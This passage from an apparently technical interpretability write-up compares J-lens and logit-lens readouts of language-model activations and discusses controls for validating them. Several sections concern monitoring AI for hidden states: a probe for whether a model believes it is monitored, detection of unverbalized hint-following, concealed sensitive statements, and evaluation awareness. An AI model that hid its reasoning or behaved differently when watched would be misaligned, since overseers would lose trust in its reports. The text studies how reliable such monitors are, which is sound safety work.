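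The replication also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's next token. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. The J-lens led on the two larger models, scoring 0.107 against 0.027 at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and leading through the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b. In the early layers of both Qwen models, both lenses scored close to zero. On Sonnet 4.5, however, the J-lens trailed on next-token prediction through most of the network. A user therefore can't tell from a model's size which lens will work better and has to run the comparison.

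*JLence* and the GPT-2 post also differ on whether fitting a lens on more text helps. According to *JLence*, lenses fitted on small samples were noisy in the earliest readable layers, and a larger Wikipedia sample visibly improved them. On GPT-2, more text made almost no difference. Refitting on more text is therefore worth trying once on a new model, but not many times.

### Looped transformers

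Wang and Reid's experiments show that a lens can fail completely on a model whose activations are full of readable content. They tested Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. A J-lens fitted in the usual way, with the final output as its target, returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, which looks just like the noise in an ordinary model's early layers.

They then fitted a separate lens for each loop, with the end of that loop as its target. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop's readout contained "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", and the second loop's contained "Italy". Both explanations for noisy readouts were therefore correct, at different depths of the model. In the second loop, the earlier lens had caused the punctuation. In the first, even a working lens produced only words close to the text, so the model had probably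 not identified the country yet.

The repair works on Ouro because the model was trained so that the output matrix can decode the state at the end of every loop into words. An ordinary transformer's intermediate layers aren't trained this way, so a user can't simply choose a nearer layer as the target for an early-layer lens and read the result as words.

Distance from a lens's target can also make a model's content appear to grow with depth. This happened with Huginn-0125, which repeats a four-layer core and whose lenses worked only within about two repetitions of their targets. When Wang and Reid used four widely spaced targets across 16 repetitions, concepts seemed to accumulate with depth. When they put a target at the end of every repetition, the trend flattened into a plateau. In an ordinary model, the early layers are always furthest from the target, so a readout that improves with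 depth doesn't by itself show that the model's content is increasing.

Results from Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid's ordinary comparison model, support the objection to next-token scores. Over a span of 39 layers, the transported activation gave the model's final top token only 2% of the time, yet "Italy" was still recoverable. Wang and Reid therefore don't use next-token agreement to decide whether a lens works at long range.

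They also decomposed activations into small sets of J-lens directions. On a question about the largest land animal, related words that the model didn't output, such as "food", were absent below layer 20 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. This result depended on requiring a minimum strength, because without one the procedure selected words at every depth. An early layer's top-ten list has the same problem. It always contains ten words, even if all of them are weak, so their strength has to be compared with a baseline.

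### Testing what the words mean

*Probes and Validity*, a set of personal research notes, distinguishes three claims about a property of an activation: a trained readout can recover it, the readout does better on the real task than on a matched control, and changing the activation along the readout's direction changes the model's behaviour. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. The notes are about probes, but the same claims apply to lenses.

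#### Shuffled labels

The control for a probe is to retrain it on random labels. If it does almost as well, it has memorised its examples. The J-lens has no labels to memorise, but a user can shuffle the expected answers, scoring the readout for a prompt about the fourth planet against "Japan" and the readout for one about sushi against "Mars". Suppose pass@10 is 0.40 with the right answers. A fall to 0.02 after shuffling would mean that the lists depend on the individual prompt, while a score of 0.35 would mean that the lens mostly returns words that suit the whole set of prompts. The J++-lens learns its weights from labelled questions, so a user should also refit those weights on the shuffled answers.

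A readout that passes this test may still reflect only a simple association, such as the one between "sushi" and "Japan", because shuffling breaks these associations along with any inferred link.

#### Baselines that use only the text

Associations require a different control, which is to predict the same result from the words of the prompt. In the LessWrong post *probing is not enough*, a probe appeared to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered the AUC to 0.50, no better than guessing. Deleting a random stretch of the same length lowered it only to 0.88, so the probe had learned to detect the tag.

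The same audit gave a less clear result for a J-lens on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered questions that contained a misleading hint, and the task was to tell from the readout whether it had followed the hint without mentioning it. The lens reached an AUC of 0.746, against 0.690 for a classifier that uses only the words in the prompt. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance. The readout may contain information beyond the text, but this test doesn't establish that.

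This control is especially important in early layers, where activations are still close to the input. For "basketball" at layer 4, a suitable baseline would rank words by how often they occur near "Jordan" in ordinary text. If "basketball" is also in the baseline's top ten, the readout isn't evidence that the model has used "Michael". But even if the readout does worse than the baseline, the model may still have used "Michael", since the text and the activation can both contain the answer.

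#### Matched prompts and fixed word lists

Changing the prompt while keeping its topic can reveal what a readout responds to. *a topic detector not a lie detector*, a small pilot on one 14-billion-parameter model, used J-lens directions to look for politically sensitive statements that the model was holding back. It paired sensitive questions with neutral counterparts, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign country and whether Iceland is. On proper nouns, the J-lens separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the logit lens. But harmless prompts about China produced 89% of the same signal. The J-lens had detected the topic better than the logit lens did, but there was little sign that it had detected concealment.

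The choice of words can matter as much as the choice of prompts. In the same pilot, the J-lens's AUC fell from 0.97 on proper nouns to 0.55 when the score included every kind of word. Someone who tries many word lists and layers will eventually get a good score by luck. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scored 22 J-lens readouts by the probability they gave to sets of words, and it chose its range of layers without using the labels. *U-Space* chose in advance a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. To support a claim about early layers, the user should choose the layers and expected words on one set of prompts and report the score on another.

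### Testing whether the model uses them

*A necessity check for linear safety probes* explains why the popular test of adding a direction to an activation and watching the output change isn't enough to show that the model uses that direction. A strong push along a merely correlated direction can move the activation into a region where the model behaves differently, even if the model never normally uses that direction. Removing the direction is a better test of use. Removal identified a direction that the behaviour depended on in 17 of the post's 22 test cases. In the other five, no single direction at the tested layer could suppress the behaviour.

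Removal experiments also need a control. *JLence* removed 40 leading J-lens directions from the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b, and the score on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6%. Removing a random set of the same size lowered the score by 31.8%. The intervention was evidently so disruptive that the drop couldn't show whether the model reasons with the J-lens directions in particular.

Wang and Reid ran a more precise version. On questions their three models had answered correctly, removing the lens direction for the relevant concept left 61–72% of the answers intact, while removing the direction for an unrelated word left all of them intact. An unrelated word's direction is a stricter control than a random direction, which usually overlaps so little with an activation that removing it barely changes the activation.

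A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. When Wang and Reid removed one concept direction from Ouro's second loop, every answer stayed the same because later loops rebuilt the concept. When they removed the ten directions that best described each activation, only 14% of the answers stayed the same, while removing ten random word directions from all the tested loops left 88% unchanged. An ordinary model might likewise recompute "basketball" at a later layer from "Michael" and "Jordan", so the early copy could be real and useful without being necessary.

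Swaps can test how specific a direction is. *JLence* replaced "France" with "China" in several models, then applied the same change to a question about Germany, where it should have no effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, the answer still fit Germany. On Gemma-2-9b, the answer changed from "Berlin" to "Beijing", so the "France" direction in that model worked more like a direction for European countries in general.

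A linear probe helps when a readout shows nothing. If a probe can use layer 4 to identify the sport of athletes it was not trained on, but the lens returns asterisks, the information is there and the lens failed to show it. If the probe also fails, the layer may lack the information or hold it in a form that a linear method can't extract. The probe is only a rough guide to depth, since the R-lens found landmarks even earlier.

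Wang and Reid argue that a J-lens can't show content that isn't influencing the next token, because J contains only influences on the output. This seems too strong. J is a fixed average over many texts and later positions, so a concept that isn't influencing the next token in one text will still appear if the model stores it in the same direction that affects the output in other texts. The J-lens misses content stored in a form that rarely affects the output in any text. Much of the content in early layers may be like this, and a probe or activation patching would be a better way to look for it.
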